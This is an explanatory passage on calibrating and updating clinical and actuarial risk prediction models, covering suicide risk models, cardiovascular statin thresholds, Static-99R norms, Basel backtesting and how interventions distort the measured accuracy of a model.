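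Within a year, 1,475 patients (1.1%) died by suicide. The C index was 0.70. Predicted risks up to 5% matched the observed frequencies well, but the model overestimated risk for the 1,780 patients (1.3%) with a predicted risk above 5%. The largest gap between the predicted risk and the calibration curve was 11.4 percentage points.

The online version of OxMIS already reported any risk above 5% as 5%. When Sariaslan and colleagues applied this cap, the largest gap fell to 0.5 percentage points, which suggests that about 5% of these patients did die by suicide. The study's protocol didn't include this analysis, but the cap predates the Finnish data, so the researchers didn't choose it to improve this result. The cap doesn't change who counts as positive at any threshold up to 5%, but it does change what a clinician tells a patient whose uncapped prediction would be, say, 15%.

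The study also reports an average gap of 0.2 percentage points between predicted and observed risk. A gap this small is less reassuring when the event is rare. Here it is nearly a fifth of the average risk of 1.1%, and a model that predicted zero risk for every patient would have an average gap of only 1.1 points.

### The redeveloped model, OxMIS2

Yu, Sariaslan and colleagues (2026), in *Redevelopment and validation of clinical risk assessment models for suicide*, replaced OxMIS with two models, one for each group of disorders. They fitted both to Swedish patients seen between 2011 and 2020 and tested them on Finnish patients from the same years.

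| | Schizophrenia-spectrum disorders | Bipolar disorder |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish patients | 48,373 | 61,684 |
| Suicides within a year in Sweden | 422 (0.9%) | 357 (0.6%) |
| Finnish patients | 52,117 | 30,444 |
| Suicide rate in Finland | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| C index in Finland | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Calibration intercept in Finland | −0.165 | 0.055 |
| Approximate O/E ratio (95% interval) | 0.85 (0.77 to 0.94) | 1.06 (0.90 to 1.24) |

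The ratios in the last row follow from the intercepts and their standard errors. The model for schizophrenia-spectrum disorders predicted too many suicides, and the interval for its ratio excludes 1. There is no clear evidence that the model for bipolar disorder predicted the wrong total. It also ranks patients better, but how well a model ranks patients is unrelated to whether it predicts the right total.

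Both models overestimated risk for patients with a predicted risk above about 3%, who made up fewer than 2% of the Finnish sample. Comparing the PPV with the threshold can reveal this kind of error. If the predictions are right, the PPV can't be lower than the threshold, because everyone above the threshold has at least that risk. At a threshold of 5%, Yu and colleagues report about one suicide for every 50 bipolar patients flagged, a PPV of only 2%. For schizophrenia-spectrum disorders, they report one for every 11, or 9%, which is above the threshold. Neither figure can be very precise, because so few patients have a predicted risk of 5% or more.

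They also report an intercept of −0.38 for the schizophrenia model on the Swedish data, after adjusting for overfitting, and interpret it as a tendency to overestimate risk. That interpretation is doubtful. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues point out that a model's average prediction matches the event rate on the data used to fit it. Estimating the intercept and slope together gives a negative intercept whenever the slope is slightly below 1 and the event is rare. At a base rate of 0.9%, where the log odds are −4.7, a slope of 0.92 produces an intercept of −0.38 even if the predicted number of events is exactly right.

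The overprediction in Finland is better established, because it was measured in new patients, using an intercept estimated with the slope fixed. Most of it seems to reflect a lower suicide rate that the predictors don't explain. Based on the Finnish patients' characteristics, the model predicted a rate of a little over 0.8%, close to the Swedish rate of 0.87%, but the observed rate was about 0.7%. It's unclear from these rates whether Finnish patients really were at lower risk or whether the two countries treat patients or classify deaths differently. Yu and colleagues corrected the total by lowering every patient's predicted odds by the same factor.

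## Correcting the predictions and moving the threshold

Yu and colleagues corrected the model's predictions by lowering every Finnish patient's predicted odds by the same factor. This correction is separate from choosing the threshold, the risk at which a clinician should act. The correction depends on how often the event occurs, while the threshold depends on how much harm a false alarm does and how much good a timely response does. The two are easy to confuse because either can change how many people are flagged. A service with too many false alarms might raise its threshold when the problem is that its predicted risks are twice as high as they should be.

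### Shifting every prediction by the same factor

The smallest correction changes only the intercept. It adds the same number to the log odds of every prediction, which multiplies all the odds by the same factor. Researchers find that number by fitting a model that holds the original log odds fixed and estimates only the intercept, as *Validation and Recalibration of Two Multivariable Prognostic Models for Survival and Independence* describes for stroke patients. When the event is rare, the O/E ratio gives almost the same factor without fitting a model.

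Suppose a model predicted 200 events and 100 occurred, an O/E ratio of 0.5. The correction adds ln(0.5), or −0.69, to the intercept. For a person with a predicted risk of 1.5%:

old odds = 0.015 / 0.985 = 0.0152

new odds = 0.0152 × 0.5 = 0.0076

new risk = 0.0076 / 1.0076 = 0.76%

A service that wants to act at a true risk of 1% can either correct the predictions and keep its threshold at 1%, or leave the predictions alone and raise the threshold to the predicted risk that corresponds to a true 1%. The predicted odds are twice the true odds, so the raised threshold is at odds of 2 × 1/99, a predicted risk of about 2%. Both methods flag the same people. A service that did both would flag only people with an original predicted risk above 3.9%, and would miss many people it meant to help.

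The shortcut fails when the event is common. If everyone has a predicted risk of 40% and only 20% have the event, the O/E ratio is again 0.5, but the odds have to be multiplied by 0.375 to fall from 0.67 to 0.25.

A similar correction applies when the base rate is known to have changed. It follows from the odds form of Bayes' theorem:

new odds = old odds × (new base odds / old base odds)

Suppose developers trained a model on equal numbers of people with and without the event, so the base odds were 1, and a clinic uses it where the base odds are 1 to 999. Correcting for this difference changes a predicted risk of 90%, or odds of 9, to odds of 9 to 999, or a risk of 0.9%. The correction assumes that the evidence has the same likelihood ratio in both populations. In the Innsbruck heart study, it would have raised predictions that were already too high. Counting the events that follow is safer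 than relying on this correction when there are enough of them.

### Rescaling and refitting

Shifting the intercept can't help a model that predicts the right total number of events but makes high risks too high and low risks too low. In an earlier example, the model predicted 95 events among people with a positive result and 5 among the rest, but 80 and 20 occurred. *Logistic recalibration* corrects this by multiplying the log odds of every prediction by the calibration slope, here 0.74, and then adding a constant, here −1.22. The predicted risk falls from 1.9% to 1.6% after a positive result and rises from 0.005% to 0.021% after a negative result, matching the observed frequencies.

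*Validation and Recalibration of PCE, China-PAR, and PREVENT Models* compares two such corrections on Chinese data. The researchers took American equations from 2013 that predict heart attacks and strokes, fitted the corrections to one part of a cohort, and checked them on another 6,203 women and 25,354 men. The simpler correction made the average prediction about right but left the slope at 0.63 for women and 0.66 for men. The fuller one brought the slopes to 0.94 and 1.01. It also cut the average gap between predicted and observed risk from 1.2 to 0.4 percentage points for women and from 1.5 to 0.3 for men. Recalibration leaves the ranking unchanged, as *A multiple‐model generalisation of updating clinical prediction models* points out, so the C index was the same after both corrections, 0.73 for women and 0.68 for men.

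Changing the ranking requires refitting the model, which means re-estimating the effect of each predictor. *External validation of models for predicting cumulative live birth* reports the results of all three methods for a model of couples' chances of having a baby through IVF. Shifting the intercept changed almost nothing because the predicted total was already close to the observed one. Logistic recalibration shrank every coefficient by about a quarter. In the original model, couples whose treatment involved injecting a single sperm into the egg had 24% higher odds of a live birth than couples having ordinary IVF. Recalibration reduced this to 17%, and refitting removed it. Recalibration could not have removed it without also removing the effect of the woman's age, because it multiplies every coefficient by the same factor.

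Refitting a model needs far more events than simpler updates do. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, shifting the intercept required estimating one number, logistic recalibration two, and refitting 15. With 100 events, even the intercept shift is uncertain by about a fifth either way. Fifteen effects estimated from those events would mostly be less accurate than the old estimates, unless the old model was very poor.

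The closed testing procedure is one way to choose between these methods. It compares the original model with progressively fuller updates and selects a fuller one only if it fits the new data significantly better. *Update and, internal and temporal-validation of the FRANCE-2 and ACC-TAVI* applies it to models of early death after heart valve replacement. In the comparison of dynamic strategies, the procedure led to fewer updates than correcting the model on a fixed schedule. But a statistically significant improvement in fit may have little practical importance. In the case study in *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*, the procedure selected a refit even though the refitted model performed only slightly differently. That paper also warns that a model developed on a small sample is probably overfitted, in which case shifting the intercept won't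 be enough.

*Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* advises researchers to measure how the original model performs on the new data before correcting it by any method. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the original model predicted poorly. The corrected model must also be validated on new cases, because the correction will fit the data used to estimate it.

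### Deriving the threshold from costs

None of these corrections says at what risk to act. Suppose that acting on a person who would not have had the event does an amount of harm H, and that acting on a person who would have had it brings a benefit B, measured in the same units. For a person with risk p, acting is worthwhile on average if

p × B > (1 − p) × H

Rearranging gives the threshold:

p > H / (H + B)

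*Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives the example of an invasive procedure for suspected cancer. If missing a cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary procedure, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. By the same formula, a doctor who uses a 10% threshold for biopsy treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, and a 1% threshold implies that it is 99 times as bad.

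*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) shows how a treatment's effectiveness affects the threshold. Its example is a hypothetical drug that prevents 10% of heart attacks and causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of the people who take it. Among 100 people with a 10% risk of a heart attack, the drug prevents one heart attack and causes one side effect, so the threshold is 10%. If the drug prevented 20% of heart attacks, the threshold would be 5%. A more effective treatment therefore justifies flagging more people, even if the test and the patients stay the same.

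This threshold applies to each person, while the minimum PPVs that Ross and colleagues calculated apply to the average of everyone flagged. A group can have an average risk well above the threshold and still include many people whose own risk is below it, who lose more than they gain. If a service can reach only a fixed number of people and all of them are above the threshold, it can start with those at highest risk.

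### Net benefit

*Net benefit* uses the same weights to judge a whole policy. It counts the true positives and subtracts the false positives, after converting false positives into an equivalent number of true positives:

net benefit = true positives / N − (false positives / N) × t / (1 − t)

N is the number of people screened and t is the threshold. At a threshold of 1%, t / (1 − t) is 1/99, so 99 false positives cancel one true positive. The test in the running example has 80 true positives and 4,995 false positives per 100,000 people, so the result is 80 − 4,995 / 99, or about 30. This makes it as valuable as a test that found 30 of the people who will have the event and had no false positives. At a threshold of 2%, 49 false positives cancel one true positive, and the result is 80 − 4,995 / 49, or about −22.

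| Policy | Net benefit per 100,000 at 1% | At 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Act on positive results | 30 | −22 |
| Act on everyone | −909 | −1,939 |
| Act on nobody | 0 | 0 |

Both columns describe the same test and differ only in the relative harm of a false alarm. Acting on a positive result stops being worthwhile when the threshold exceeds 1.6%, the test's PPV. If the threshold is below 0.021%, the risk after a negative result, it is better to act on everyone. Between these limits, acting on positive results is the best of the three policies. The threshold for a phone call could fall in this range, while the threshold for a detention order would be far above it.

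The guidance papers reviewed in *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* increasingly recommend net benefit over accuracy, which weighs false positives and false negatives equally. Net benefit also penalises predicted risks that are too high or too low, which the C index does not. If a model's predicted odds are double the true odds and a service acts at a predicted risk of 1%, it flags people whose true risk is only 0.5%, for whom acting does more harm than good on average.

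Net benefit also varies by chance. With 80 true positives, the confidence interval around a net benefit of 30 runs from about 12 to 47. Vickers and colleagues argue that a decision-maker should pick the policy with the highest expected benefit whether or not the difference is statistically significant, and use confidence intervals mainly to decide whether more research is needed. This makes sense when someone has to choose now and switching is easy, but it is less persuasive when a new model would take years to install.

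### Flagging as many people as will have the event

Another way to set a threshold is to flag as many people as are expected to have the event. This *prevalence matching* has some appeal, since a test that flags 5% of people when 0.1% have the event seems to overstate how common the event is. If the share of people flagged equals the base rate, there are as many false positives as missed events, so the two kinds of error cancel out in the total number flagged.

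That is useful for estimating how common a condition is. Suppose 10% of people have a depressive disorder, and researchers set a questionnaire's threshold so that 10% test positive, with a sensitivity of 80%. In a region where 12% have the disorder, about 11.6% will test positive, which may be close enough for a survey. Misclassifying some people doesn't matter here, because nobody acts on the individual results.

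For rare events, even the estimate is poor. In the model with a C index of 0.81 and normally distributed scores, a threshold that flags 100 of 100,000 people would flag only about 103 if the base rate doubled to 0.2%, because nearly all the positives are false.

It is a worse way of deciding whom to help:

| Rule for the same model | People flagged | Events found, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| As many positives as events | 100 | 3 |
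| Predicted risk of 1% or more | about 660 | 11 |
| Predicted risk of 0.1% or more | about 26,800 | 73 |

If the service flagged only as many people as the model predicts events, it would miss 97 of the 100 people who will have the event. How many people it should help depends on the harm of a false alarm and the benefit of a timely response, and the number of events doesn't measure either. If a phone call is worthwhile at a risk of 0.1%, the service should call nearly 27,000 people, even though the model predicts only 100 events.

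### Cardiovascular risk in the United States

American guidelines on preventing heart disease provide an unusually full record of both kinds of change. Heart attacks and strokes are much more common than most of the events discussed so far, so researchers could measure the errors precisely. In 2013, the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association published the Pooled Cohort Equations, which estimate a person's risk of a first heart attack or stroke within ten years. Doctors used them to decide who should take statins to lower their cholesterol. According to *Cardiovascular Risk Prediction Models and Scores in the Era of Personalized Medicine*, the first validation came a year later. Predicted and observed risks agreed when the predicted risk was below 7.5%, but the equations overestimated risk above that level.

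The 2013 guideline panel had already built a correction for overprediction into its threshold. According to the *2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (Blumenthal and colleagues, 2026), trials had shown a net benefit from moderate doses of statins at a ten-year risk of 3% or more, but the panel told doctors to start considering statins at 5% because the equations might predict too many events. If a predicted 5% really means 3%, the true odds are about 0.59 times the predicted odds. Later data suggest that this correction was about right. In *Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations*, Murphy, Hershey and colleagues (2026) followed 6,098 people for a median of ten years and found O/E ratios of 0.50 to 0.64 across the four risk categories.

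The adjusted threshold helped doctors choose patients for statins, but the predictions were still too high. A doctor who told a patient that their risk was 5% would have overstated it, and anyone who used the equations for another decision would also have relied on an overestimate.

In 2023, the American Heart Association introduced new equations called PREVENT, developed on about 3.3 million people and validated on another 3.3 million. They typically predict a risk 40 to 50% lower than the old equations do for the same person. In the data that Murphy and colleagues analysed, the O/E ratios improved to between 0.81 and 1.15, while the C index stayed almost the same (0.727, compared with 0.730 for the old equations). *External Validation of the American Heart Association PREVENT Cardiovascular Disease Risk Equations* (Scheuermann, Brown and colleagues, 2024) also reports better calibration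 for deaths in a sample representing the US population, but there the ranking improved as well.

Keeping the old thresholds with the new equations would have changed treatment drastically. *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility* reports that, among 36,430 primary care patients not taking statins, eligibility would have fallen by 78%. The 2026 guideline panel lowered the thresholds instead:

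| Predicted risk at which the category starts | 2013 equations | PREVENT, 2026 guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Borderline | 5% | 3% |
| Intermediate | 7.5% | 5% |
| High | 20% | 10% |

In *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, Khan and Eaton summarise the advice as considering a statin from a predicted risk of 3% and recommending one from 5%. Correcting the predictions and lowering the threshold together barely changed how many adults reached it. Among the 70 million adults aged 40 to 75 whose eligibility depended on their predicted risk, 26 million had reached the old 5% threshold and 25 million reached the new 3% one.

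Blumenthal and colleagues base the new thresholds on the trials, the correspondence between the old and new scales, and the number of people affected. Only the trials provide a reason to treat people at 3% risk. The other two reasons would have kept treatment at about its old level, whether or not that level was right. The calculation from the trials resembles the drug example above. A moderate statin dose prevents about 35% of heart attacks and strokes, so at a 3% risk doctors must treat about 95 people to prevent one. Treating roughly the same number causes one new case of diabetes. The calculation counts a heart attack and a case of diabetes as equally bad, although the panel acknowledges that they are not. If a heart attack or stroke were twice as bad as a case of diabetes, the threshold would be 1.5%.

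The effects on individuals were small. In Murphy and colleagues' cohort, the share of people recommended a statin fell from 55.2% to 50.4%. Of the 506 people who lost the recommendation, 4.9% had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 5.6% of the 215 who gained it. With only 25 and 12 events, this difference is no real evidence that the new rule is better at identifying whom to treat. Most of those who lost the recommendation were still in the range where a doctor may consider a statin.

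A much larger change came from a new rule for adults aged 30 to 59 whose ten-year risk is below 3% but whose 30-year risk is at least 10%. The American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026) reports that 41% of adults with no cardiovascular disease and no current treatment are now eligible for consideration, up from 26% under the 2018 guideline, and that this rule accounts for most of the increase. The rule uses a longer follow-up window, in which more events occur, rather than correcting a prediction or moving a threshold on the same scale.

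The 2025 guideline on high blood pressure also switched to PREVENT, but *Implications of the 2025 AHA/ACC high blood pressure guidelines* explains that the predicted risk now covers all cardiovascular disease, including heart failure. According to *Updates in the 2025 AHA/ACC Hypertension Guideline*, the guideline recommends drugs for people with blood pressure of at least 130/80 and a ten-year risk of 7.5% or more. This risk threshold isn't comparable with the 7.5% in the old statin guideline.

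Researchers also disagree about which equations give the right risk for this decision. *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* confirms that the 2013 equations overestimate risk overall. But among people who took no statins, the 2013 equations were close to the observed risk except in the highest tenth, and PREVENT predicted too few events. Part of the apparent overprediction may therefore have come from patients who were already getting treatment. This matters because a doctor deciding whether to prescribe a statin needs to know the patient's risk without one.

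### Static-99R

Static-99R is a ten-item scale for people convicted of sexual offences. Separate tables of norms convert its scores into expected rates of reoffending. The developers have revised the norms as newer samples showed lower rates. A revision changes the probability that a court or parole board sees for each score, but leaves the scores and the ranking unchanged.

The rate varies a great deal between populations. *Testing the Static-99R as a Global Screen for Risk of Sex Crime* (Sandbukt, Skardhamar and colleagues, 2020) followed 858 people for an average of six years after their release from Norwegian prisons, and 29 of them (3.4%) committed another sexual offence. In the Swedish sample in *A Static-99R Validation Study on Individuals With Mental Disorders*, the reported percentages imply that 11 of 100 people did so within five years. A single table of predicted rates can't be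 right for both groups unless their scores account for the whole difference in rates. The Static-99R therefore has separate norms for routine samples and for groups selected as high-risk.

In the Swedish study, the routine norms fitted much better than the high-risk ones, with an expected-to-observed ratio of 1.43 (an O/E ratio of 0.70). If the ratio refers to the five-year group, the norms predicted about 16 reoffenders and the study observed 11. The interval for the O/E ratio then runs from about 0.35 to 1.25, so this sample alone would not justify another revision.

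In *Long Term Recidivism Rates Among Individuals at High Risk to Sexually Reoffend*, the high-risk norms overestimated reoffending at 5 and 10 years but matched it well at 15 and 20. Lowering the expected rates for every period based on the five-year results would have made the long-term predictions worse. Reoffending came later than the norms predicted, so the correction needed to vary with the length of follow-up.

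### Correcting only part of the way

With few events, a correction can easily do more harm than good. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model predicts eight events a year, and a service multiplies the odds by the latest O/E ratio every January. By chance alone, six or fewer events will occur in 31% of years and ten or more in 28%, so in about six years out of ten the service would make a correct model's odds wrong by a quarter or more.

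A partial correction reduces this risk by staying closer to the old predictions when there are few events:

correction factor = (k + observed) / (k + predicted)

The constant k expresses how much the service trusts the old model. The formula treats that model as if it had already passed a test in which it predicted k events and k occurred. With k = 10, which amounts to believing that the true O/E ratio is probably between about 0.5 and 1.7, the results are:

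| Predicted | Observed | Full correction | Partial correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.77 |

The partial correction is nearly the same as the full correction when 200 events were predicted. If three were predicted and none observed, the full correction would set everyone's risk to zero, while the partial correction lowers the odds by about a quarter. Choosing k is a judgement, ideally based on how much O/E ratios have varied in similar settings. The service should choose it before seeing the new count, because someone who chooses it afterwards can get almost any factor between no correction and the full correction.

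### A rule fixed in advance

Bank supervisors have used a fixed rule of this kind since the 1990s. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, introduced it in *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). Every day, a bank's model estimates a trading loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. Supervisors count the *exceptions*, the days on which the actual loss was larger than the estimate. Over 250 trading days, an accurate model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average.

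The current version, in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, sorts the count into three zones. Each count has its own multiplier, which raises the capital the bank must hold. The probabilities below come from the Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Probability if the model is accurate | Probability if the true rate is 3% of days |
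|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 1.50 | 89.2% | 12.8% |
| 5 to 9 | Amber | 1.70 to 1.92 | 10.8% | 65.1% |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 | 0.03% | 22.1% |

The Committee rejected a single pass mark because none would work well. Failing every model with five or more exceptions would fail 11% of accurate models and pass 13% of those with three times as many exceptions as they should have. The amber zone lets supervisors ask the bank for more information before concluding that its model is wrong.

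The rule also keeps the correction separate from the tolerance for risk. The target remains a loss exceeded on 1% of days, and the multiplier is meant to bring a model that underestimates losses back to it. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest a true rate of 2%. If losses follow a normal curve, the loss exceeded on 1% of days is about 1.13 times the loss exceeded on 2%, and 1.50 × 1.13 gives the multiplier of 1.70. The other multipliers match the same calculation to within about 0.02, so they include little allowance for extreme losses being more common than a normal curve predicts, although the Committee writes that this concern was important in setting them.

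Unlike the partial correction, the Basel rule makes no change for up to four exceptions and then corrects in full. It also assumes exceptions are independent, although a financial crisis can produce many in a few weeks. In its earlier *Application guidance*, the Basel Committee conceded that such a test can't reliably separate good models from bad, but it preferred a clear rule to leaving everything to judgement. One reason to prefer a rule is that a bank has a strong interest in explaining its exceptions away.

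A screening service could adopt a similar rule. If its model predicts eight events a year, it might decide beforehand to keep the model unchanged when between 3 and 14 occur. If the model is correct, the count will fall outside that range in only about 3% of years. But if the model predicts twice as many events as it should, the count will still fall within the range in about three years out of four. The service should therefore add up its counts over several years. After five years with 40 events predicted and 20 observed, the interval for the O/E ratio would be 0.31 to 0.77, which would be a good reason to correct the predictions.

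## When acting on a positive result prevents the event

Screening services flag people to help them, and when the help works, some of the predicted events don't happen, which can make an accurate test look inaccurate. If a service predicted 40 events over five years and observed 20, its model may be wrong, or the service may have prevented the other 20.

Suppose that 100 of the 100,000 people in the example would have the event if nobody acted on the test results, and that 80 of those 100 are among the 5,075 people who test positive. The service helps everyone who tests positive and prevents half of the events in that group. A researcher who counts the events will find 40 among people who tested positive and 20 among those who tested negative.

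| | Nobody acts | Help prevents half | Help prevents all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events among positives | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| Events among negatives | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80% | 67% | 0% |
| PPV | 1.6% | 0.8% | 0% |
| O/E ratio | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| C index | 0.875 | 0.81 | 0.47 |

The predictions are the same in all three columns, and they were right about what would have happened without help. In the last column, the test looks slightly worse than chance because the help always worked.

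The results in the middle column could also be mistaken for overfitting. The O/E ratio is 0.5 among the positives and 1 among the negatives, so the calibration slope falls from 1 to 0.84 and the C index also falls. Researchers need records of who received help to distinguish overfitting from prevented events.

### Correcting a model for its own success

Recalibration makes the problem worse. Multiplying everyone's odds by the O/E ratio of 0.6 lowers the predicted risk after a positive result from 1.6% to 0.95%. If the service only helps people whose predicted risk is at least 1%, it will help nobody, and all 80 events among the positives will occur the following year. The total will be 100 against a prediction of 60, so the next correction will raise the predictions and the service will start helping people again. This could alternate indefinitely, because each year's data would seem to justify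 the next change.

Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019), in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, argue that the more effective a model and the response to it are, the faster the model will appear to degrade. They warn that refitting the model may not be the best remedy, and recommend including the interventions in it. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* also argues that a model's predictions may become inaccurate once doctors follow them, because the model was developed using data from patients whose treatment it had not influenced.

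### Risk without action

The decision to help someone depends on their *risk without action*, the probability that they will have the event if the service doesn't respond to the test result. Their *risk under current care* is their probability of having the event given everything the service now does, including its response to positive results. For people with a positive result in the example, the risk without action is 1.6% and the risk under current care is 0.8%.

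A hospital planning how many emergencies it will have to treat next year needs the risk under current care, while the threshold formula uses the risk without action, because the benefit of acting comes from events that would otherwise have occurred. Even without that action, people may still see their usual doctor and get help for other reasons, so a validation has to specify which response it leaves out. The same issue arises when a company adds safeguards to an AI model after a worrying test result.

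### A better C index can hide harm

A model can also do harm while appearing to work well. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer. It restricts the treatment to the patients a model predicts will live longest, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws the treatment from the patients it would have helped.

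Suppose there are 500 patients of each kind. When everyone receives radiotherapy, 60% of those with slow-growing tumours and 40% of those with fast-growing ones survive six months. Without it, the figures are 60% and 20%. The new policy causes 100 more deaths, but the C index rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' outcomes are further apart.

A calibration check would reveal a problem in this case, since the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be calibrated both before and after its introduction only if using it didn't change outcome rates among patients with the same prediction. If the predictions match the observed rates at both times, those rates can't have changed. Either nobody's treatment changed, or it changed only in groups where the change had no average effect. Benefits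 to some patients could still cancel out harm to others with the same prediction. The proof assumes a single yes-or-no predictor and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one.

If the hospital retrains its model on the new data, the warning will disappear, because the model will predict 20% survival for fast-growing tumours and be perfectly calibrated. The patients will still go without radiotherapy. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives a similar example. A model predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. Because this is below 10%, doctors don't connect the patient to a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, and the patient dies. Retraining on such deaths makes the predictions for later transplant patients even worse.

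Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show, in a simplified setting, that the meaning of a change in the C index depends on whom a service helped before. If it used to help nobody and now helps people at high risk, a lower C index indicates benefit and a higher one indicates harm. If it used to help everybody and now helps only people at high risk, the reverse is true. In practice, the C index can also fall because a model transfers poorly to new patients, so a lower value doesn't prove that the service is working.

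### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general framework for predictions that influence what they predict. Machine learning usually assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues instead write D(θ) for the distribution that results when people act on a model with parameters θ. They then judge the model by its average error on the data that its own use produces:

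performative risk of θ = expected loss of model θ on data from D(θ)

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on data collected while its predictions are being acted on gives back the same model. Suppose a group's risk is 2% without help, and a service gives more help to people with higher predicted risks. The help lowers the actual risk to 2% minus half the predicted risk, so a prediction of 2% leads to an actual risk of 1%. Retraining then lowers the prediction to 1%, which leads to an actual risk of 1.5%. With repeated retraining, the predicted and actual risks both settle at 1.33%.

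Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges in this way if, among other conditions, a small change in the model causes a sufficiently small change in the data. A threshold can violate that condition because a tiny change in a prediction can switch the help on or off, which is why the service in the earlier example keeps alternating.

The idea is much older than machine learning. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) traces it to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who believed that an authoritative economic forecast would necessarily invalidate itself. Later scholars replied that a forecast can come true even if it influences the outcome, provided the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate prediction is always achievable, but adds that such predictions are often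 undesirable. The stable prediction of 1.33% is accurate, but a service deciding whether to help this group needs to know that their risk would be 2% without help.

### A silent period

The most direct way to measure the risk without action is to run the test, record the scores and show them to nobody until the follow-up window has closed. This works if clinicians can't see the scores and if other care stays much the same afterwards. This method doesn't show whether the help is effective. In the example, withholding the scores for a year would also allow 40 events that the help would have prevented.

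Researchers can avoid that problem by applying the test to records from before the service existed, when nobody could have acted on the results. However, the patients and their usual care may have changed since then.

### Random allocation

A service can instead help a randomly chosen half of the people who test positive. In the example, about 40 events would occur in the half without help and 20 in the other half. The half without help provides an estimate of the risk without action. Comparing the two halves provides an estimate of the effect of help, a ratio of 0.5 with an interval of about 0.29 to 0.86. About 20 more events would occur than if the service helped everyone who tests positive. If staff help some of the people assigned to go without, the study will underestimate both the risk without action and the effect of help.

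Withholding the intervention from only 10% of the positives would lead to about four additional events. But that group would have only about 508 people, and if eight of them had the event, the interval for their risk would run from 0.7% to 3.1%.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomising caregivers, rather than patients, to have access to the model or not. Comparing average patient outcomes between the two groups shows whether using the model helps patients, which matters more than whether its predictions come true. However, such a trial needs more patients than one that randomises them individually, because patients are clustered by caregiver.

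### Comparing people on either side of the threshold

People who score just below and just above a threshold are nearly alike, but only those above it get help. A sudden drop in the event rate at the threshold therefore measures the effect of the help. This design, called *regression discontinuity*, doesn't withhold help from anyone who would otherwise have received it, but it assumes that staff follow the threshold, that nobody adjusts scores to get a patient over it, and that no other service starts at the same score.

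The main drawback is low precision, because few people are close to the threshold. Suppose there are 1,000 people on each side, the risk without help is 1%, and help prevents half of the events. We would then expect ten events below the threshold and five above it, a ratio of 0.5 with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.17 to 1.46. The result also applies only to people near the threshold, and the help may work differently for those at much higher risk.

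### Adjusting for a known treatment effect

When trials have already measured how well the help works, an analyst can reverse its effect arithmetically:

risk without action = observed risk / (1 − share of people helped × share of events the help prevents)

In the example, 0.8% / (1 − 1 × 0.5) recovers the original 1.6%. This method doesn't require withholding help from anyone, but the result is only as accurate as the assumed effect. If 40 events occur among people who test positive, the estimated number without help is 48 if the help was as effective as the phone calls in Ross and colleagues' study (a 17% reduction), or 85 if it was as effective as the therapy (a 53% reduction).

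The observed count can't show which assumption is right. If a model predicts 80 events among the positives and 40 occur, the model may have been accurate and the help prevented half of the events, or the model may have predicted twice as many events as it should have and the help did nothing.

The adjustment is simplest when the help is new and is introduced with the model. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools in the Presence of Confounding* describes harder cases, in which some patients received the help before the model was introduced, or the standard of care changes at the same time. The analyst then needs to know how many people received help because of the model, not just how many received it.

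### When is it acceptable to withhold help?

At a risk of 1.6%, help that prevents half of the events prevents one for about every 127 people who receive it. If good trials have shown that the help works and the service can afford it for everyone with a positive result, withholding it just to measure the test is hard to justify, especially when the event is death. A service that offers help to everyone who tests positive has to rely on comparing people just above and below the threshold or on statistical adjustment.

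Random allocation is easier to defend when nobody knows whether the help works, or when there isn't enough for everyone. If a service has places for only half the people who test positive, a lottery helps as many people as any other method would, but it doesn't put those at highest risk first. The people who lose the lottery should still get their usual care. Researchers can exclude anyone in immediate danger, although the results then won't apply to those people. They can also decide in advance how large a difference between the groups would end the study.

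### REACH VET

Since 2017, the health service for US veterans has used a suicide risk model in a national programme called REACH VET. Every month, the model scores about six million patients and flags the 0.1% with the highest scores at each facility, about 6,000 people in total. Coordinators alert the clinicians, who review the patients' care, contact them and may draw up a safety plan for a suicidal crisis.

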